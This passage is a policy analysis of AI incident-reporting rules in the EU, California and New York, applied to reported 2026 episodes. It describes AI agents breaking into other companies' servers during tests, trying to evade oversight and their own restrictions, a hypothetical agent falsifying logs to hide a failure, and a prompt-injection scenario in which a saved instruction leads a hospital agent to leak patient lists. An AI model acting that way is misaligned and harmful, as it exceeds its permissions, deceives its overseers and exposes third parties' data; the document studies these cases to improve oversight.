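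Data protection offers a wider route to reporting. Suppose an agent breaks into an online pharmacy during a test and downloads the prescriptions of 50,000 customers. The developer now holds health data without any legal ground, which infringes rules that protect a fundamental right even if nobody falls ill or loses money, and 50,000 people should count as a large scale. But a break-in doesn't always involve an infringement of this kind. If the agent had opened only a server of public price lists, no personal data would be at stake, and the pharmacy could have had adequate security. Fischer and Presta say that most of the rogue attacks reported so far did not expose personal data, so this route would not have applied to most of them.

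A breach can also qualify later if it indirectly leads to harm, as the theft of the weights would once the water plant was damaged. The developer would then have to report it, but too late for the report to be of much use as an early warning.

### What California and New York require

The EU is not the only jurisdiction that obliges AI developers to report incidents. No US federal law clearly does so, but California and New York have both enacted the duty. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian statute, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, and an official analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same definition:

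- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

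Although this list covers breaches and misconduct, only its deception clause applies without harm. If thieves copied a large model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was injured. This is in tension with a common argument for the law, made in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, that governments need to know about such incidents so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. They could still intervene in time in some cases, because a single injury triggers the duty to report and may occur well before a catastrophe.

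The deception clause has two limits. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test would therefore not obviously be exempt, because it is designed to test whether a model can break into a server, not whether it lies. The second limit is much stricter, because the deception must show a higher risk of 50 deaths. An agent that falsifies a log to hide a failed task has deceived its developer, but the developer could reasonably say that this doesn't show such an increase in risk.

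New York's legislators first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act, which also covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then agreed a compromise that replaced much of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Because the wider trigger was removed in a political bargain, its removal is weak evidence about whether it would have worked.

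The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four events almost word for word, differing mainly in the recipient and the deadline. In California, developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. In New York, they must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's law, SB 53, is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate, and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer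 and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the shared definition.

The table compares the laws for models large enough to fall under all of them. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumptive threshold. California and New York share a column because their definitions match.

| Event | EU Act, Article 3(49) | Code, on the broad reading | California and New York |
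|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if serious | No |
| An agent breaks into another company but causes none of the listed harms | No | Yes, if serious | No |
| An agent downloads 50,000 people's prescriptions | Probably | Yes | No |
| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, and no harm follows | No | Probably not, unless it also breaches security | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
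| Developers lose control of a model and somebody breaks a finger | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| One person dies after a chatbot gives bad medical advice | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these laws covers everything on the list. A developer would have to report stolen weights before an injury only under the Code, and only the American laws are aimed at deception. A combined trigger would use the Code's breach entry and SB 53's deception clause, with a lower threshold than catastrophic risk.

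China already requires some conduct involving AI to be reported without waiting for harm. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2023 regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. The regulation is meant to control information and has no direct link to catastrophic risk, so it offers little guidance on stolen weights or escaped agents.

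### What a report about an agent should record

A conduct trigger is useful only if a report can explain the conduct. The Code's root cause analysis focuses on inputs, outputs and failed safeguards, which suits a chatbot that gives one bad answer. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, use other software, store notes and pass work to other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents that records all this, and the Act's logging articles don't specify fields for tool use, memory changes or delegation.

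Suppose the hospital assistant reads a supplier's web page that contains a prompt injection, in this case a hidden instruction to send patient lists to an outside address. The assistant saves the instruction in its memory. Three weeks later a pharmacist asks for a stock check, and a second agent working under her account finds the saved instruction and sends the lists. If the developer looks only at the last input and output, it sees a harmless request followed by a leak.

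Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 fields that would help to reconstruct such a case, in three groups:

- **The agent and its path:** messages, reasoning text, the origin of outside data, everything the agent read or wrote, and how much autonomy it had by design and in practice.
- **What it could do and did:** the limits of trust between components, the tools available and those it used, its actions on the operating system, the identity and credentials it used, and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task.
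- **How the parts worked together:** which agents existed by design, which ones took part, the protocols that coordinated them and the messages between them.

In the hospital, investigators would trace the data to the supplier's page, find the date in the memory log, and see from the delegation chain that the pharmacist had asked only for a stock check. The proposal is probably most useful for distinguishing what an agent could do from what it did. If the assistant had access to email it never needed for stock checks, the hospital can remove that access regardless of any faults in the model.

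The list comes from expert opinion, and the paper does not test it on a real incident or say which fields should be mandatory. All 17 would be too much for a five-day report, and some would be dangerous to send. If a report included working credentials, anyone who broke into the regulator's systems could use them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might target a company to force it to disclose trade secrets in its incident report, and that a compromised agent could alter its own logs. They therefore separate what a company records from what it discloses, and suggest tamper-resistant logs and standardised reports that use broad categories instead of free text. Under Article 55, a company could store all 17 fields, send a short summary first, and give the AI Office the rest on request.

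### Duplicate notices

A company that suffers a breach may already have to notify cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and another report may duplicate that work. The American laws deal with this sensibly by letting each state designate a federal rule at least as strict as its own, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York also requires the developer to copy the state on each report it sends to the federal authorities. The EU could similarly let a provider attach its existing notice and add only the model's name and role in the events.

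When a model attacks somebody else, the victim's notice and the developer's report overlap less than they seem to, because the victim reports what happened to its servers and the developer reports what its model was doing there.

### Trivial breaches of instructions

Models often depart from instructions, for example by writing 250 words when a user asked for 200. A trigger that covered every such departure would produce far too many reports. Even cases that sound serious can be common. In ten evaluation runs cited by Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. At the same rate, a developer that carried out 500 comparable runs a month would have 950 events to report each month. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably provoke more of this behaviour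 than ordinary use does, so the rate doesn't apply to customers' conversations.

A workable rule would base the reporting threshold on what the model got past. It would require a report if a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, defeated a security control, copied its own weights, or hid its actions from the people supervising it. The 250-word answer involved none of these, so it would not need a report. The developer could combine repeated events with the same cause in one report, as the Code already allows for similar serious incidents. The Commission would still need to provide examples, because the Code doesn't define "serious" for breaches, and a company could otherwise dismiss nearly all of them as minor.

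### Error or misconduct

It is often hard to tell whether a model misbehaved or a person made a mistake. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports Google's account of the Gemini case, in which the model found information online and guessed passwords for systems that it treated as part of the test. The model may have exceeded its instructions, or a tester may have written them badly. The difference can decide a criminal case, because the main US hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself.

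A reporting rule can avoid the question of who was at fault by depending only on whether the system's owner had given permission. If a tester mistakenly gives an agent the address of a real company, the agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still break in. The company's servers are as exposed as they would be if the agent had disobeyed. The GDPR already works this way, since its definition of a personal data breach includes accidents. Investigators can decide later who was at fault, using the delegation chain and the other fields that Pustozerova and colleagues propose. The deception clause in SB 53 is harder to apply, because a false log entry could be an attempt to mislead the developer or just a wrong answer.

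Detection is a bigger problem for this view than intent. ECO reports that Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A developer with poor monitoring would find fewer breaches to report than a careful one. When an agent enters another company's servers, the AI Office may be able to compare the victim's logs with the developer's reports, but a thief who copies the weights may leave traces only on the developer's systems.

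## The view that near misses and new dangerous capabilities should be reported

If a developer's tests show that a model can break into well-defended software, that is neither a serious incident nor a breach as long as the model stays inside the test environment. Some researchers still want developers to report such findings, and near misses, to authorities, because it may be too late to prepare after the first injury or break-in.

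### The case for early reports

Serious accidents are rare, so an authority that counts only accidents learns slowly. For example, hospital pharmacists might stop 600 dangerous drug orders from an AI assistant in one year, while two others get through and injure patients. The developer corrects the model, and the next year only one order injures a patient. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because at the old error rate there was a 41% chance of one injury or none. A fall in stopped orders from 600 to 300 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This comparison assumes that stopped orders and injuries have the same causes, and that pharmacists report equally diligently in both years.

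Officials can learn even less from catastrophes, because they are rare. If the chance of one is 2% a year, there is an 82% chance of ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the danger is low.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) describes what a mandatory reporting scheme should collect. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it counts near misses as incidents and proposes the same standard components for near misses and harmful events, including the type of event, the severity of the harm, technical data and context. An authority could then compare the orders that pharmacists stopped with the ones they missed. Wei and Heim found that the literature on AI governance generally supports incident reporting, and they include near misses in their own definition partly because safety science does.

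Few governments have a scheme for reporting near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Their indicator combines the two, so the share with a working near-miss scheme may be smaller.

The main argument for reporting new dangerous capabilities is that it gives people time to prepare, since an ability found in one model may soon appear in others. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Four months later, OpenAI reported a large advance in the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. The companies used different tests,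 so the two models may not be equally capable, but software makers could have used those four months to look for flaws in their products.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to turn such findings into warnings. Whoever discovers a capability would send the evidence to a clearinghouse, and this reporting could be mandatory or voluntary. The clearinghouse would pass important reports to defenders, the agencies and companies that can analyse and respond to the threat.

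The proposal is for the United States, but the EU could do something similar. If tests showed that an unreleased model could attack the remote-access software used by electricity companies, the AI Office could tell the software's maker and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They might then use the model to find the software's flaws. The proposal calls such capabilities "dual-use" because they can help defenders as well as attackers.

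### How a developer discovers a new capability

Developers discover many capabilities through their own evaluations. Signatories to the Code run light tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and carry out a full risk assessment before release.

Outsiders may find something the developer missed, although a criminal who does so will probably not report it. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

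A released model can also gain an ability without any change to its weights. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If somebody connects the model to software that checks each step and allows five tries at it, the success rate rises to 97% per step and 73% for the whole attack, assuming the tries are independent. Better instructions or more computing time can have a similar effect. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

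### Reached, not ruled out, or already misused

A company that says its model has reached a capability threshold claims to have direct evidence of the ability, such as a working attack on a hardened system. When a company says it cannot rule the threshold out, the model has done too well on the available tests for the company to be confident that the ability is missing, but the tests don't prove that it is present. OpenAI then looks for stronger evidence, for example by having human experts try to make the model carry out the dangerous task.

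People can misuse a model that is below every capability threshold, for example by using a mediocre one to write convincing fraud emails, and a model above the highest threshold may never hurt anyone. Misuse that leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49) is already reportable, so a reporting trigger based on capability would be most useful before misuse begins. It could require a short notice when a company cannot rule out that its model has reached a threshold, and a fuller one when the company confirms that it has. If later tests show that the model has not reached the threshold, the company should have to report that too, so that the AI Office does not keep preparing for a danger that does not exist.

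### Where these findings go under EU rules

A dangerous capability or a near miss is not a serious incident by itself, so Article 55 does not require an incident report. The AI Office can still learn of it through other documents, including two from the Code. The Framework explains how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and the Model Report gives the company's reasons for considering a particular model's risks acceptable.

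| Route | What starts it | When the AI Office hears |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under Article 52 | A model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier, or the provider learns that it will | Within two weeks |
| Updated Framework (Measures 1.3 and 1.4) | A review finds that the Framework needs changing, for example after near misses or a change in capabilities | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
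| First Model Report (Measure 7.7) | The company places a model on the market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
| Updated Model Report (Measures 7.6 and 7.7) | Something materially undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
| Alert under Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the tier | When the panel sends the alert |
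| Serious incident report (Measure 9.2) | A serious incident occurs, and near misses seem connected to it | By the final report |

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has to demonstrate only that its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk tier, which it can do with a figure for training compute. The provider does not have to notify again if a model already in the tier gains the ability to attack power stations.

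In the Code's documents, signatories divide each main risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The AI Office should therefore receive a forecast of a dangerous capability before any model has it, although the company can give a wide range of dates.

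Model Report updates can be slow. Suppose an outside researcher shows on 1 March 2027 that a released model can help design a dangerous virus when connected to specialist software. The developer has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time", and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations alone. If the company confirms the update after eight weeks, on 26 April, the AI Office receives it by 3 May. The broad reading of the Code allows only five days to report stolen weights.

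The timing is stricter when the developer causes the change. If the developer itself connected the model to the specialist software, it would have to complete the update before offering the new version. The Code also requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

A model still in development can go unreported for longer, because its first Model Report is due only when it goes on the market. Reports on a company's existing models must describe in general terms how its next models may differ, but such a description is much less informative than a test result.

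Near misses can be grounds for updating either document, even when they involve another company's similar model. But one wrong drug order that a pharmacist stops would rarely undermine the case for a model used by millions of people. The AI Office might first learn of hundreds of stopped orders when the developer reports an overdose, because Measure 9.2 then requires data on patterns that seem connected to the overdose. If no overdose happens, the stopped orders will not appear in any incident report.

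Companies that have not signed the Code must also evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, but the Act sets no dates for sending the results to the AI Office.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission's panel of independent experts can raise a concern without waiting for a developer to report it. Under Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must name the provider's contact point and set out the facts and reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu, and the panel can include information it has gathered itself.

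At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to the Commission's implementing rules on Springlex (2025). *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. The Office either uses its powers, for instance by demanding documents or evaluating the model, or closes the alert.

Article 91 lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the panel must justify the request. A developer's public warning would give the panel a good reason to ask, but it may never hear about an unpublished test result and so be unable to act on it.

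### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI published such a warning on 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if it can attack unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

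OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing but did not mention the AI Office.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the model had reached the level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In work led by human experts, it also escaped from a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

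OpenAI released the model two days later, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate classifiers were supposed to catch requests the model did not refuse. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and only a small group of trusted testers would have its most powerful hacking capabilities.

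### What each trigger would have required

The table applies the possible triggers to these findings, using the Code's five-day deadline for breaches throughout.

| Trigger | Report on Astra before or around its release | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | None, because the tests caused no known harm | None |
| Unauthorised conduct or a security breach | Probably none | None |
| A threshold that the developer cannot rule out | Astra may have reached the Critical level | 11 August |
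| A threshold that the model has reached | Astra has reached the Critical level | 6 September |

The entry for unauthorised conduct is uncertain. In the tests that OpenAI described on 1 September, Astra never tried to bypass a safety check or attack the systems around its task. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI claimed the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, and a trigger that covered deception might have applied to such behaviour.

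One capability trigger would have required a report by 11 August, more than three weeks before the release. The other, triggered by confirmation, would have allowed a report as late as 6 September, three days after the release, so a rule of that kind would also have to require a report before release.

Under the existing rules, OpenAI probably had to send an Article 52 notice well before August, once it knew how much compute the training would use, but that notice did not have to mention hacking. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it has endorsed the Code. Under the Code, the Model Report was due on 3 September if the first release placed Astra on the EU market. OpenAI could have delivered the full report as late as 24 September if it had sent an interim report and the AI Office had accepted that it was acting in good faith.

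The finding probably also required OpenAI to change its Framework. The public summary has three tiers for hacking, and the top one has almost the same wording as the Critical level. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but Astra had reached the top one. Unless the full version already had a fourth tier, OpenAI needed to add one and send the AI Office the new text.

No public record shows what the AI Office received about Astra, or when. The Office has to keep these documents confidential, so the lack of a record does not mean that OpenAI missed a deadline. The Commission does sometimes comment. Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, a separate security incident. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic that Constantin described in October concerns agents that hacked other companies,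 not Astra's test results.

ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web. Access to Mythos had taken five months from Anthropic's announcement, but even the faster access to Astra came too late to influence its release. In May the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. The Commission can now demand access, but it has to know that a model is worth examining, and it would learn that from a capability report.

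The scientific panel could also have acted on the August announcement. If it had sent a complete alert on 10 August, the AI Office would have had to process it by 24 August, ten days before the release. Some members might have objected that a capability OpenAI could not rule out was not yet a "concrete identifiable" risk, but the panel needs only a reason to suspect such a risk.

### Where to draw the line

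Critics of a wider trigger can fairly say that nobody knows where its limit would be. Sidhu and colleagues list two problems as open, how to separate a near miss from an incident and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. One workable rule would require a report only when a single safeguard, or luck, prevented serious harm. In the hospital, a wrong dose that the pharmacist stopped would count if nobody checked the order after her. The ordering software might block most wrong doses before she sees them, and those would not need a report. Monthly totals would be enough for repeated errors with the same cause.

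Reporting new capabilities is difficult for a different reason, which is that each company writes its own thresholds. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but its public evidence covers V8, one browser and one operating system. The company may well have more evidence, and its caution was sensible, but another developer with similar results could decide that its model had not reached the threshold. A developer that sets higher thresholds would also report later. The AI Office receives the signatories' full Frameworks, so it could compare them and set a common minimum, such as a working attack on an unknown flaw in a widely used product.

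### Reports that contain dangerous details

An explanation of how a model escaped from a browser could help someone repeat the escape. The Code already creates some of this risk, because Model Reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a hacking test, those samples might contain working attack code. The Decoder reported that a Commission spokesman gave no specifics when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to such models.

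People who find a cybersecurity flaw usually tell those who can repair it before telling anyone else. OpenAI said it was doing this with the two flaws that Astra found in V8. A capability report could follow the same principle. The AI Office would receive a short notice naming the threshold, the strength of the evidence, the safeguards and the planned release date. Software makers would receive the details of flaws in their own products, and officials who needed to see the attack code could inspect it on the developer's premises. Until they inspected it, officials would have to rely on the developer's summary, which is a reasonable trade-off for not storing working attacks in another place.

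### A reason to test less

A company that has to report every dangerous capability might prefer not to find any. It could run fewer tests, give the model weaker tools or stop after a few attempts, and then truthfully state that it had found nothing.

The Code limits this by requiring signatories to test their models at least as hard as the relevant criminals would, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. Regular reports also help, because they are due whether or not the company has found anything. The AI Office could ask for the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time behind each negative result, so that a company could not present a light test as evidence of safety. It could also state that an early notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the Code already does for serious incident reports.

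Several proposals rely partly on voluntary reports of near misses. In 2024, the research centre CSET recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with a channel for members of the public. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal for the United States. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures.

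A voluntary scheme gives companies less reason to stop looking for near misses than a mandatory one would, but the number reported would still depend on how carefully each company looks. The AI Office could partly correct for this by asking every company to state in its regular Model Report how many near misses it recorded and how it looked for them.

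## What was reported in the 2026 incidents, and whether the law required it

Whichever reporting trigger the law uses, the provider is usually the first to decide whether an event meets it. Four episodes that became public between July and September 2026 show how OpenAI and Anthropic made that decision under the present rule. In each, AI agents acted on someone else's computers. The public record clearly shows a formal report to the AI Office for only one of the four.

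### The four episodes

| Episode | What happened | Who discovered it | When the Commission knew | Formal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's Claude models broke into their systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July | Unclear |
| DseWiki, 11 May to 2 July | OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board | Independent researchers, who published in early September | By 7 September | Disputed |
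| RubyGems, May | OpenAI agents targeted an online software registry | Independent researchers, who published on 11 September | By 18 September | No |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI agents broke into the platform's servers during a test | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the attack to its agents | By 23 July | Yes |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack quickly once it knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not known about the attack earlier. On 23 July Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Even if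 the notification arrived that day, it came two days before the Code's five-day deadline for a serious breach.

Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three cases in its own review. Commission officials said on 31 July both companies had told them about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

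Unlike a formal report, a briefing like this lets the company choose what to mention and does not oblige it to give regular updates. According to ECO, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in November that both companies had reported incidents, but she did not say which incidents. Anthropic may therefore have filed a formal report that is not public. It suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, so it probably knew of at least one breach by then. If it did, and that breach was serious, the Code's deadline for reporting it was 28 July.

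The wiki episode involved the largest number of agents. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, or about 280 edits a day. The agents stored results on the wiki, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

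The researchers and OpenAI disagree about what happened at RubyGems, a registry that programmers use to share software written in the Ruby language. According to Euractiv, the researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the rest.

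Outsiders discovered three of the four episodes. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules at the time and concludes that those rules have important gaps. That conclusion is reasonable, although four publicised cases are a biased sample. The AI Office keeps incident reports confidential, so an incident that a provider reported and nobody leaked would not appear in the table.

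### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

On 7 September journalists asked Regnier about the wiki. He said the Commission was fully aware of the incident. According to ABC Color, he then confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) both took him to mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki or RubyGems incidents.

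The two accounts seem to come from the same remarks. Euractiv supports its statement about the wiki with a link to its own earlier story about a Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Hennis quotes those words from Regnier's answer on 7 September. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which he had already confirmed in July, and some journalists may have assumed he meant the wiki because they had asked about it.

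Both accounts may also be partly right. The Code lets a signatory cover similar incidents in one report, so OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki in an update about the Hugging Face incident. The Commission might then say both that it had a report and that OpenAI had not filed one about the wiki. There is no public evidence for this.

Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely to be correct, because it is later and covers each of OpenAI's three episodes by name. But the spokesperson it quotes directly confirmed the lack of a report only for RubyGems, not for the wiki. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date and subject of what it sent, since the AI Office's duty of confidentiality does not prevent a company from describing its own report.

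### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by the German think tank cep, applies this exclusion to the Hugging Face attack because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

The first of those grounds may apply to only one of the two models involved. EFE reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model carried out the attack, and it described only the second as pre-release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, Article 2(8) would not exclude OpenAI's testing of it, because that exclusion covers only testing before release.

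The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. This would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it was testing a different version because it had switched off the mechanisms that normally stop the model from carrying out high-risk activities. The more advanced model might also count as already on the market if OpenAI built it from the same run as a released model.

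The same check applies to the models in Anthropic's tests, which Anadolu Agency named as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the answer depends on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market by the day of the breach. It is hardest to argue that the Act covers the internal model.

People who think the Act also covers unreleased models can point to several other passages:

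- Recital 115 says that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".
- Article 55(1)(b) tells providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development.
- Article 52 makes a provider notify the Commission once it learns that a model will reach the compute threshold, which can happen long before release.
- Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks along the "entire model lifecycle".

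These passages are weaker evidence than they look. Companies keep developing models after release, so the recital and Article 55(1)(b) would still have a purpose even if Article 2(8) excluded everything before release. Article 52 shows that legislators could write an explicit pre-release duty when they wanted one. The Code is a voluntary commitment that binds only the companies that signed it, and it cannot remove an exclusion from the Act.

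The Commission relies instead on its broad reading of "placed on the market". It told MLex (2026) that internal use such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic might count, and that it would decide case by case. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A safety test is arguably essential to selling the model. If the agents read customers' private records, the test also affected their rights.

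Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told MLex that case-by-case decisions were "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point. Under the Commission's approach, a company might not know when it starts a test whether the Act applies to it, since that could depend on which server the agent reaches during the test.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in which the company gathers data on how a system performs its intended purpose. Anthropic's tests are a poor fit for that definition because their connection to the internet was accidental. Help Net Security reported that a misconfiguration had given the supposedly isolated environments live internet access.

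### Whether the harm has to occur in the EU

Article 3(49) does not say where the harm must occur. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report to the authority in the member state "where that incident occurred", so they need a European location to know where to send the report. Article 55 sends every report to the AI Office and mentions no place, which suggests that it also covers harm outside the EU. That reading suits Article 55's purpose, because an attack on an American company can reveal a fault in a model that European hospitals use.

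However, the Act exists to protect people and the market in the Union, so a court might decide that the duty covers only incidents with a European connection. Under Regnier's test, the Act applies during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission might want that information to decide how serious the breaches were, or because it thinks its powers depend on the answer.

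The wiki is a German site, so it has the clearest European connection of the four, but the harm there was probably the smallest. Hugging Face is an American company with many European users, so an attack on its servers could affect the internal market even if the servers were in the United States.

### Which of the four harms fits

None of the published accounts mentions a death, an injury or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That leaves property and fundamental rights.

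In the Hugging Face case, HSF Kramer reports that the intruder took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys for the company's internal systems, and spread through several of them over a weekend. The argument that this was damage to property is weak. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the permanence of the damage matters under the Commission's draft guidance, and Hugging Face could reinstall its servers and replace its keys. The cost of the investigation, which may have been high, is not damage to property.

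The argument from data protection is stronger. An employee's login details are personal data, and so are users' names and private messages if the agents reached them. HSF Kramer explains that the legal analysis of a personal data breach is the same whether or not a human attacker was involved. It is harder to tell whether the infringement was large enough to qualify. A dozen engineers' passwords probably would not be enough, but the account details of 100,000 users probably would.

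The same test applies to the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. If those systems held only test files, there is no obvious listed harm, but a single system could hold thousands of patient records.

Hennis checks the wiki incident against the four harms and finds that none clearly fits, because a site owner can delete unwanted pages and the agents mostly wrote to one another. The RubyGems incident does not fit either, even on the researchers' account, because looking for a way to exploit a flaw is at most a near miss until someone's software or data is damaged.

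| Episode | Was the model on the market? | Best-fitting harm | Did the Act require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | One of the two models, apparently | Infringement of data protection rights | Arguably, depending on the data |
| Three organisations | Depends on the model and the date | Infringement of data protection rights | Possibly, depending on the data |
| DseWiki | Not publicly clear | None | Probably not |
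| RubyGems | Not publicly clear | None | Probably not |

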